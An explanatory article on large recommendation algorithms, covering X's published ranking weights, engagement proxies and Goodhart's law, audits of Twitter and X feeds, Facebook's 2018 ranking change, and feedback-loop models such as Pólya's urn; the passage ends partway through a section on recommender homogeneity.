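# Unintended behaviour in large recommendation algorithms: how it arises, why it is hard to audit, and who is responsible

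## How does a recommendation algorithm decide what to show?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is the set of machine-learned models that selects and orders what each user of an online service sees. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the home page of YouTube, the rows of films on Netflix and the suggestions in online shops. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social networks adopted them in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Services use recommenders mainly because far more material exists than anyone has time for. Instagram has reported that by 2016, before it began to rank its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

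The operator of a recommender is the company that builds and runs it, along with any owner who controls that company. The operator chooses what the system should maximise, normally something that serves its business, and the models learn from records of past behaviour which items will do that. Some of the results are unintended behaviours, meaning regular patterns in what the system shows that the operator neither specified nor aimed for. Critics say recommenders favour angry posts, favour one political side and lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. A common reply is that users get what they choose. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how recommenders work.

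### One feed request

Suppose someone opens X, formerly Twitter. X is a convenient example because it has published its ranking formula, including the weights, though what outsiders can learn from the code is a separate question.

The system first cuts the whole stock of recent posts down to a list short enough to examine closely. Engineers call this retrieval, or candidate generation. For Twitter in 2023, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) puts the list at roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. According to X's description of the code (2026), the current system also draws on two pools: recent posts from followed accounts, and posts from everyone else. For the second pool, one neural network turns the user's history into a long list of numbers (an embedding) and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two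 lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Retrieval is fast and crude, but it matters because any post it misses is never scored.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words.

A more computationally intensive model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining candidate. In May 2026, X listed fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Most are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Narayanan reduces the method to one question that nearly all large platforms try to answer: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? Similarity is based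 mostly on behaviour, so users count as similar if they engaged with the same posts, and posts count as similar if the same users engaged with them.

These predictions are not very accurate, at least for individuals. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they see, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But across millions of people, a small advantage in predicting who will react to which posts is enough to determine which ones spread.

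### The ranking score

The system now has a set of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. That number is the ranking score:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)

The operator sets one weight for each action, such as a like or a reply. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is more provoking, so the model gives it a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

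| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

B ranks well ahead of A when a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but A comes first when the two count equally. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns, so the order changes only because of a business decision about the weights. B moves ahead as soon as a reply counts for more than one and a half likes.

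The ratio of ten is realistic. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* reports that in the weights X published in August 2026, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5. The reply weight was 13.5 before X cut it.

Some weights are negative. A predicted report counts −234, while a predicted like counts 0.5. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what other people have already done. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes had misread the weights as applying to counts. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to make any difference. In the example, where a like counts 1, a report would count −468 in the same proportion. If the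 model gave post B a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report from this user, B's score would fall by 0.47 to 0.07, behind A.

X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates. This lets engineers store a score and reuse it; by JOPR's reading, a refresh within three minutes may reuse the same scored pool. It also means that no term in the sum measures the feed as a whole, so ten furious posts in a row can each get a high score.

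### Rules after the score, and records after the feed

Only the final rules deal with the feed as a whole. On X, an author's first post in the list keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step thins out posts that are too similar, and visibility checks remove spam, gore and similar content. If post B were its author's fourth in the list, its score would fall from 0.54 to about 0.18, and post A would overtake it. JOPR reports a few thousand candidates at the start of a request, 50 after ranking and 35 in the feed.

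Then the user scrolls, and the app records what happens. The records are added to the user's history, which the models use as input for later requests, and they become training data when the operator next retrains the models. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos. The records are harder to interpret than to collect, because people pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so a click on the first post may reflect its position more than its appeal.

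This cycle, in which recommendations shape users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes training data, is a feedback loop. One consequence is that the data can affect what an algorithm recommends more than its code does. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan notes that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

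### How operators choose the weights

An operator wants people to come back, advertisers to pay and perhaps the public to think well of it. Nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects any of those goals, but engagement, such as replies, can be measured within seconds for every post. The system therefore optimises engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the operator or the user wants.

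Platforms use different proxies, and the choice affects what users see. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012. Sexualised and misleading thumbnails became widespread, and the company switched to expected watch time, under which a video that viewers abandon after a minute is credited with only one minute. Twitter's published formula of 2023 seemed to leave out the time a user lingers on a post, and Narayanan approved, because people linger on many things they would never choose to like or share. X's August 2026 weights do count viewing time, adding 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, and posted a chart of "user active seconds", according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk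 just changed X's algorithm* (2026). X did not disclose how much influence the new models have, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

Operators choose the exact weights by running A/B tests. Suppose an engineer proposes raising the reply weight from 10 to 12. The company applies the new weight to a random sample of users, keeps a control group on the old one, and compares the groups on measures such as how many people open the app on a given day, how long they stay and how much revenue they bring in. If the new weight does better, the company applies it to everyone. Some companies automate part of this process with algorithms that test variants and shift users towards the ones that perform better.

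A/B tests are reliable for what they measure, but they can miss slow effects and effects that spread between users. Most changes are never tested for long enough to reveal slow effects. In an unusually long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The second problem is more basic, and longer tests would not fix it, because the method assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another. If a new weight made public debate nastier, users in the control group would be exposed to the nastier debate too, and the test might show no difference. Narayanan argues that such society-wide effects cannot be measured this way even in theory.

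The weights also change over time. Facebook weighted a reshare at 30 times a like in 2018 and cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. On X, the weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72 over the following months, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Mick is a single user who reads each release with an AI model, so the series needs some caution, although Business Today gives the same starting figure. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, which suggests that someone was adjusting the weight by trial and error.

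### Advertisers, commissions and owners

Services often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, for advertisements and ordinary content (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). Advertising can still affect where ordinary posts appear, including posts by people with no connection to the advertiser. To protect advertisers' image, X's default ad system sorts ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands, and can reorder them so that ads appear only next to suitable posts.

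Online shops can include earnings directly in the score, and Stray and colleagues report that direct optimisation for profit is most developed there. The arithmetic is the same as before, with commission in place of the weight. An item with a 2% chance of a sale and a commission of 10 dollars is worth 20 cents per showing, while one with a 4% chance and a commission of 3 dollars is worth 12 cents. A shop that ranks by expected commission will put the first item on top, although the customer is twice as likely to buy the second.

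Owners or managers may also have aims that no test of usage would produce. NYU's CSMaP reports in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that Twitter's 2023 code doubled the scores of paying subscribers for people who did not follow them and quadrupled them for people who did. A doubled score does not mean doubled reach, which depends on how users then respond. Critics have also accused Musk of raising his own reach and that of accounts with views close to his. Leibniz-HBI reports this accusation in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* but doubts that a partial release of the code can settle it.

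### From hand-written formulas to Grok

Early feeds used little machine learning. In 2010 Facebook ordered posts by a formula named EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Engineers wrote the closeness formula by hand and chose to give photos more weight than text. By 2018 Facebook was using a machine-learned model to estimate the probability of each interaction, then applying manually set weights to those estimates. The formula no longer included a general preference for photos, and the model instead learned each user's preference from the data.

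X has taken this further than most. It published the code of its new recommender in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. The ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's AI company xAI. Its main input is the sequence of things a user has liked, replied to and shared. X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, and Social Media Today reported that Musk has described the algorithm as "purely AI" driven since November 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm.

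People set the weights, the 75% figure for strangers, the sliding scale for repeated authors and the filters, so "purely AI" is an overstatement. But the layer of human judgement about content is gone. In 2010, a Facebook engineer who wondered why photos were doing well could look up the photo weight. X's engineers have no photo weight to look up, and would have to experiment on their model to find out.

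### What people specify and what the model learns

The operator's staff specify the objective, the weights, the rules applied before and after scoring, and the data (which actions the app records and which of those records go into training). The models learn the embeddings and the probabilities. In the worked example, a person chose the weights of 1 and 10, but the model learned the 5% chance of a reply to post B. Post B may insult a football club, and this user may tend to answer insults, but the model contains no rule about insults or football, only a pattern learned from who replied to what.

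Such regularities can reproduce categories the operator left out. Some years ago, Black subscribers to Netflix complained that it showed them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan observes that both could be right, since a model can infer something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it.

Other patterns are emergent behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that arises from the interaction between the model, its users and the people who supply content, and cannot be found in any one of these alone. American politicians, for instance, learned to be less civil online because they noticed that uncivil posts drew more attention. Users reacted to those posts, and the system promoted what users reacted to. No engineer wrote a rule in favour of rudeness, and a model trained only on polite politicians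 would have had little rudeness to promote.

Researchers measure the strength of any such effect as amplification, which is how much more the recommender shows an item than a stated baseline would. The result therefore depends on the baseline.

### Four cases

Whether an effect is intended is a separate question from whether the operator knows about it, and arguments about responsibility go wrong when people confuse the two. Most effects fall into one of four cases.

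Some behaviour is designed, such as Twitter's boost for paying subscribers. Someone decided on the boost and wrote it down, and it did roughly what it was intended to do.

Behaviour can also be both unintended and unknown to the operator. MediaPost reported in *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026) that in July 2026 X fixed a fault in its recommender that may have pushed too much material from accounts users don't follow into the main feed. This was an ordinary programming fault, and it would count as unknown for as long as X was unaware of it. Learned patterns are harder to catch because they don't come from an error in the code.

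A third case is behaviour that is unintended but foreseeable. The operator does not aim for the effect and may not have looked for it, but a competent person could have predicted it from the objective. A company that gives more reach to posts that get clicks should expect thumbnails made to get clicks. A high weight on comments encourages posts designed to draw comments, which some publishers were already writing. A former social media producer for Fox News has described deliberately posting divisive material for this purpose. X seems to have reached the same conclusion about replies. In late 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply and wrote that predicted replies would not count for labelled posts. Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was in force.

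The last case is unintended behaviour that a company discovers and keeps. Facebook provides a documented, though partial, example. It surveyed users, trained a model to recognise posts they considered "bad for the world", and found that such posts were more common among those with high reach. Facebook then built a version of its ranking that demoted them. The demotion worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Facebook had not set out to spread these posts, and the weaker version did reduce them somewhat, but it knowingly left the rest in place to avoid the drop in usage it had measured.

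A single pattern can move through several of these cases without any change in the code, because an internal study or a news story can alert the company to an effect it didn't know about. Users see the same feed before and after, so telling the cases apart requires evidence of what people inside the company knew and when.

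## Why does ranking by engagement promote what users say they do not want?

Ranking by engagement relies on a correlation between engagement and quality. People mostly click on, like and answer posts they are glad to have seen, so posts with high predicted engagement are better on average. But a feed has room for very few posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter's users were writing about 400 million posts a day and reading only a few hundred each. Whether the correlation holds among the few posts with the highest scores therefore matters more than whether it holds across all posts. A post can score that high because it is very good or because something else about it makes people react.

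### A good proxy that fails at the top

Ranking by engagement can promote posts that users say they do not want, even when the model predicts engagement perfectly. In an invented example, a recommender has 100 candidate posts of four types for one user.

| Type of post | Number | Chance that the user engages | Chance that the user would say "show me posts like this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 30 | 1% | 20% |
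| Decent | 40 | 2% | 50% |
| Good | 25 | 3% | 80% |
| Provoking | 5 | 4% | 10% |

Across the 100 posts, the two percentages have a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. Engagement is a decent proxy if the feed has room for 30 posts. Ranking by engagement then picks the five provoking posts and all 25 good ones, and the user wants 68% of them, compared with 47% of 30 posts picked at random. If the feed has room for only five posts, all five are provoking and the user wants 10% of them. The predictions are already correct, so improving them would not help. Slightly worse predictions would improve the feed, because a few good posts would get in by mistake. Real feeds, such as X's, show a far smaller share of the available posts than five in 100.

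The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Some loss is unavoidable even if provocation has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a post's score is its value to the user plus its power to provoke, and that these are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. Then, on average:

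value above the mean = score above the mean × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of provocation)

If provocation has twice the standard deviation of value, its variance is four times as large. A post that scores 10 points above the mean is then only 2 points more valuable, and the other 8 points are provocation. The top posts are still better than average, but by much less than the difference in scores. The table shows a worse case, in which the most provoking posts are also the ones the user wants least. The number of provoking posts will also rise above five if the people who write posts notice what scores well.

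A Facebook employee made much the same point in an internal note that Gizmodo published in *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*. The employee argued that if problematic posts are often more engaging than others, ranking by engagement risks favouring them. Researchers have to measure whether real feeds look like the table.

### Comparing Twitter's feed with a chronological one

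*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had selected for each person, and covered the page so that the person did not see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline.

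Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they now felt about each side.

The chronological baseline already reflects whom each person follows, including any angry accounts, so the difference between the feeds is what the ranker adds. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

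| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most here, though people often quote only the final one. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one. Politics was the only topic on which the ranker chose tweets that users wanted less, and the effect was small. This audit therefore supports a narrow claim about political material, where the ranker also added the most anger, but not the broader claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with things people don't want.

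The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers partly on whether people come back. Readers did feel happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier (+0.27), sadder and more anxious.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants had to answer questions about every tweet, which is not how people normally use Twitter. Angry readers might also see anger that isn't there. To check for this, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed the same overall pattern.

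The researchers then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted. They scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1. Compared with Twitter's own selection, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less hostility between political sides.

However, this feed had the side effect of removing tweets from the other side, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship among political tweets. Hostility fell because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. The pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's ranker had supplied half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents.

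### When a reply means disagreement

Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds, so their results do not show which kind of engagement leads the algorithm to promote what users say they do not want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) identifies replies as a possible cause.

The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about each of 19 basic values from a standard psychological scheme, such as tradition, caring and dominance. An extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X ranks, and the posts available from accounts the person followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach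 the ranked feed, and compare them with the values each person said they cared about.

The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if they put them in reverse order and 0 if there is no relation. People's values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. Their values had an average correlation of −0.150 with the values that the ranker amplified (−0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans).

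The Republican figure is close to zero, and its sign changed in a second, preregistered study, which found +0.037 for Republicans and −0.199 for Democrats. A cautious reading is that, in both studies, X's ranker tended to go against Democrats' stated values and had little relation to Republicans' stated values.

The researchers then looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats, who on average replied to posts that went slightly against their values.

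Replies were 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If a user replies to a post to argue with it, the model predicts more replies to similar posts. Those posts then rise in the feed, so the user sees more to argue with.

This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it by experiment. They also had few replies to study, about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

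The study also does not explain the gap between the parties. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X might contain more right-wing material for Democrats to disagree with, or that Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike. He did not want to speculate further. The study cannot settle whether X's feed favours one side.

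Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary of the paper from the university where much of the team worked, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper did not find this for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement.

In response to the study, Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, largely accepted the mechanism it described. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest cause of "ragebait" (posts made to provoke), and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The size of that drop is his own claim. His admission is more useful than that figure because it means X knew about the effect before it made the change.

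*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* instead classes replies as thoughtful engagement, because a reply takes more effort than a like. Among tweets with equal total engagement, it found that replies made up 33% of the engagement for tweets linking to unreliable sources and 46% for tweets linking to reliable ones. Both this finding and the earlier one can be true, because a careful correction and an insult both take some typing. X's score gives a predicted reply from a given user to a given post the same weight, whatever the user is likely to write.

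### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had met the same difficulty years earlier, and leaked documents show what its staff knew. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reports that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017 and that the company feared people would eventually stop using the service. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He said the change was for users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company was also responding to the fall in engagement, though this motive was less publicised.

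The new target was a points total for "meaningful social interactions". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes internal notes that give the initial scale. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, including the angry face, earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, roughly one with at least five different words, earned 30. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.3 for complete strangers. A stranger's five-word insult could therefore earn 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

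To help set these weights, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, though staff had little more than a month to settle the numbers. But the researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz that the internal note did not mention asking about the content of posts or comments. A comment is probably more meaningful than a like on average, but the formula gave every comment the same weight, including hostile ones. The high weight on reshares also conflicted with the survey, in which many people said they placed little value on others resharing their posts.

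The change worked by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the decline in comments, and in tests it mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

Within months of the change, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher, whose memo was titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers.

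Political parties were adapting too. According to an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India.

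Some of these witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, and a party would rather not take responsibility for its own nasty campaign. The click data are harder to dismiss because they came from Facebook's own analysts.

In the Facebook case, writers also changed what they posted in response to the ranking, an effect that Milli and colleagues could not observe. They compared two selections from the tweets that existed on a given day. If writers had already learned to be angry because angry tweets get more engagement, the chronological feed also contained more anger, and the comparison understates the ranker's effect over the years.

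Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, including removing the boost for posts that the model predicted long chains of users would comment on and reshare. In the spring of 2020 the company removed the boost for civic and health posts, where early tests had shown that doing so reduced false content. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not want to launch it broadly if that would significantly reduce "meaningful" interactions. By then Facebook knew about the effect and kept it, except in those categories and the few countries where it had made changes.

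Facebook cut the points for an angry-face reaction from 5 to 1.5, and then to zero in a second change planned for around October 2020. According to a document from that July, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

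None of this shows how much angrier the 2018 change made Facebook. About fourteen months after it, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive subjects did well and angry reactions dominated many pages, but cautioned that the same material might have risen without the change. Researchers saw engagement with local Republican parties' pages jump on Facebook in autumn 2018 but not on Twitter, as Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. One of them, Kevin Reuning, said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

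### Does engagement show what people really want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people's actions are better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. Economists have traditionally taken this view. They distinguish revealed preference, which is what people's choices show they want, from stated preference, which is what people say they want. For example, someone may tell a researcher that they want sober political reporting because that answer sounds respectable, and then spend the evening reading insults.

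Some evidence supports the defenders of ranked feeds. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal Facebook presentation from 2018 that called the case for ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal", because use of the service fell at once wherever the company switched ranking off. The presentation's author also thought that ranking had made friendships on Facebook shallower. In Milli and colleagues' audit, users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

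The political results are a reason to think participants' answers were sincere rather than just respectable. Their answers removed opponents from the feed but left in attacks on those opponents. Participants who wanted to look good would presumably have asked for less hostility overall and more exposure to the other side.

A deeper problem for the defence is that, if actions reveal what people want, different actions reveal different things. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, following, liking and reposting all agreed with people's stated values, but replying did not. The operator therefore still has to choose how heavily to weight each action. Facebook (2021) says it does this partly by asking people in surveys which actions are meaningful and worth their time, so even its use of behaviour to infer preferences depends partly on what people say they want.

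*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing two recommenders, one based on what people actually wanted to consume and the other on what they ideally wanted to consume. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Defenders of engagement ranking are therefore right that people enjoy what they click on, but enjoyment in the moment was a poor guide to whether people thought the service was good for them.

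Promoting what users say they do not want is a problem for operators too, since they need people to come back. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop in which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking algorithm can improve retention. This suggests that asking people what they want can sometimes predict what they do later, such as whether they return, better than counting their clicks. However, survey answers are scarce, and platforms still rank mainly by engagement.

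There is also no clean record of what people would have chosen without the ranker. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the ranker influences whom they follow. Even a chronological feed of those accounts partly reflects earlier rankings.

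## What happens when the system learns from behaviour it has caused?

A recommender trained on clicks can learn an apparent preference that its own earlier choices produced. Users mostly click on what the system shows them, so click records reflect both what users like and what the system happened to show. Researchers call this algorithmic confounding. A small model shows how large the error can be, even for a user whose tastes never change.

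### Two categories and a run of luck

Suppose a user likes football and cooking videos equally and clicks on whichever appears. The system starts with a count of one for each category, adds one for each click, and chooses the next video's category with probability proportional to its count. The first video is equally likely to be either. If it is football, the counts become 2 and 1, and the next video has a two-thirds chance of being football.

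After two videos the counts are 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, and each of these has a probability of one third. (Two football videos in a row, for example, have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3.) The pattern continues. After n videos, any particular order containing k football videos has the probability

k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

and there are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), whatever k is. A history of 98 videos is therefore as likely to contain 98 football videos as 49.

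Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn. In the original version, someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. In the long run, the share of each colour settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user in the example therefore has a 40% chance of ending up with a feed in which one category takes up at least 80%, and a 10% chance of a feed with between 45% and 55% football. If the system had tossed a coin for each video instead, football's share after 1,000 videos would be between 45% and 55% more than 99% of the time.

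The share settles because each click changes it less as the total grows. By the thousandth click, one more can move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. An engineer looking at a user with 80% football would infer a stable preference for football, since the model's prediction matches the user's clicks. The mistake becomes visible only if someone divides clicks by showings in each category, which gives 100% for both because the user clicked on everything shown.

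Luck matters most for new users. If the system started with 100 clicks in each category, the share would almost always stay between 40% and 60%.

Real recommenders do not usually show items in proportion to past clicks. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a general version of the model, in which the chance that the next ball is black can be any function of the current share of black balls. The share tends to rise where that chance is higher than the share, and to fall where it is lower. If a system with two categories squares their click counts before comparing them, a category with 60% of the clicks gets 69% of the next recommendations, and its lead grows until it has nearly everything. If the system takes square roots instead, the same category gets 55% and drifts back towards half. A ranker that always puts its top prediction first behaves more like the system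 that squares the counts.

People also search and browse for themselves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) includes this in a simulation that starts from real data on users and items. Simulated users pick from the recommendations with a set probability and otherwise choose on their own. The urn model can include such choices too. If the user follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise picks either category with equal probability, the football share always returns to half eventually, but extremely slowly. By a formula in Franchini's review, a user with 80% football after 100 clicks would still have about 69% after 10,000, and halving the distance from 50% takes roughly a thousand times as many clicks. A user who followed recommendations only half the time would be down to 53% after 10,000.

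### When interests change as well

Unlike the urn model, in which users' tastes stay fixed, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows tastes to change. It represents a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall with what the user sees and clicks on. The paper calls the interest degenerate if this number moves without limit away from its starting value.

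Their first theorem concerns a user who is shown the same item endlessly. Suppose there is some level above which the user's interest always has a chance of rising further, and below which it always has a chance of falling further. Then, with probability 1, the interest will eventually rise or fall past any limit, although it may come back. The second theorem adds two conditions. Each step has a maximum size, and on average very high interest rises, and very low interest falls, by more than some fixed amount per step. The interest then eventually rises or falls without limit and does not come back.

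The proofs make no assumption about how the recommender works. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, for such a user, the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process unless it stops showing the item.

They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a stock of 100 over 5,000 steps. All except the one that chose at random quickly narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to five items. Accuracy made this worse. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, because those algorithms sometimes tried items they knew little about. A steady supply of new items slowed the process, since a fixed stock means some items must be shown repeatedly. A little randomness made the perfectly informed recommender worse, because it led to items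 whose appeal grew faster, and only larger amounts slowed the process.

The model's weak point is its assumption that showing users something makes them more interested in it. In the simplest version, each showing multiplies the user's interest by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, interest after 50 showings is 117 times its starting level. If k is −0.1, because the user gets bored, it falls to half a percent of that level. We can't determine from the mathematics which of these describes real people, and presumably both do, for different things. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) adds that some kinds of random noise in a user's interests prevent runaway growth even when the set of items is fixed.

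Some evidence of narrowing comes from real users. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that the films recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time. But they acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, so a narrower set of films could also mean that people had worked out what they liked.

### Different people, similar behaviour

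In the urn model, identical users drift apart. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found the opposite effect, that different users became more alike. The two results are compatible because the urn model keeps a separate count for each user, while most of the recommenders that Chaney and colleagues tested learn from many users' clicks together, so what one group happens to click on early affects what everyone else sees.

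They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at every step. In one version, they trained each recommender once. In the other, they retrained it at every step on all the data so far, including clicks that its own recommendations had caused.

To measure similarity, the researchers paired each user with the one the system treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had used by the number used by at least one of them. Two users who have each used ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should have some items in common, so the researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew what every user would find useful.

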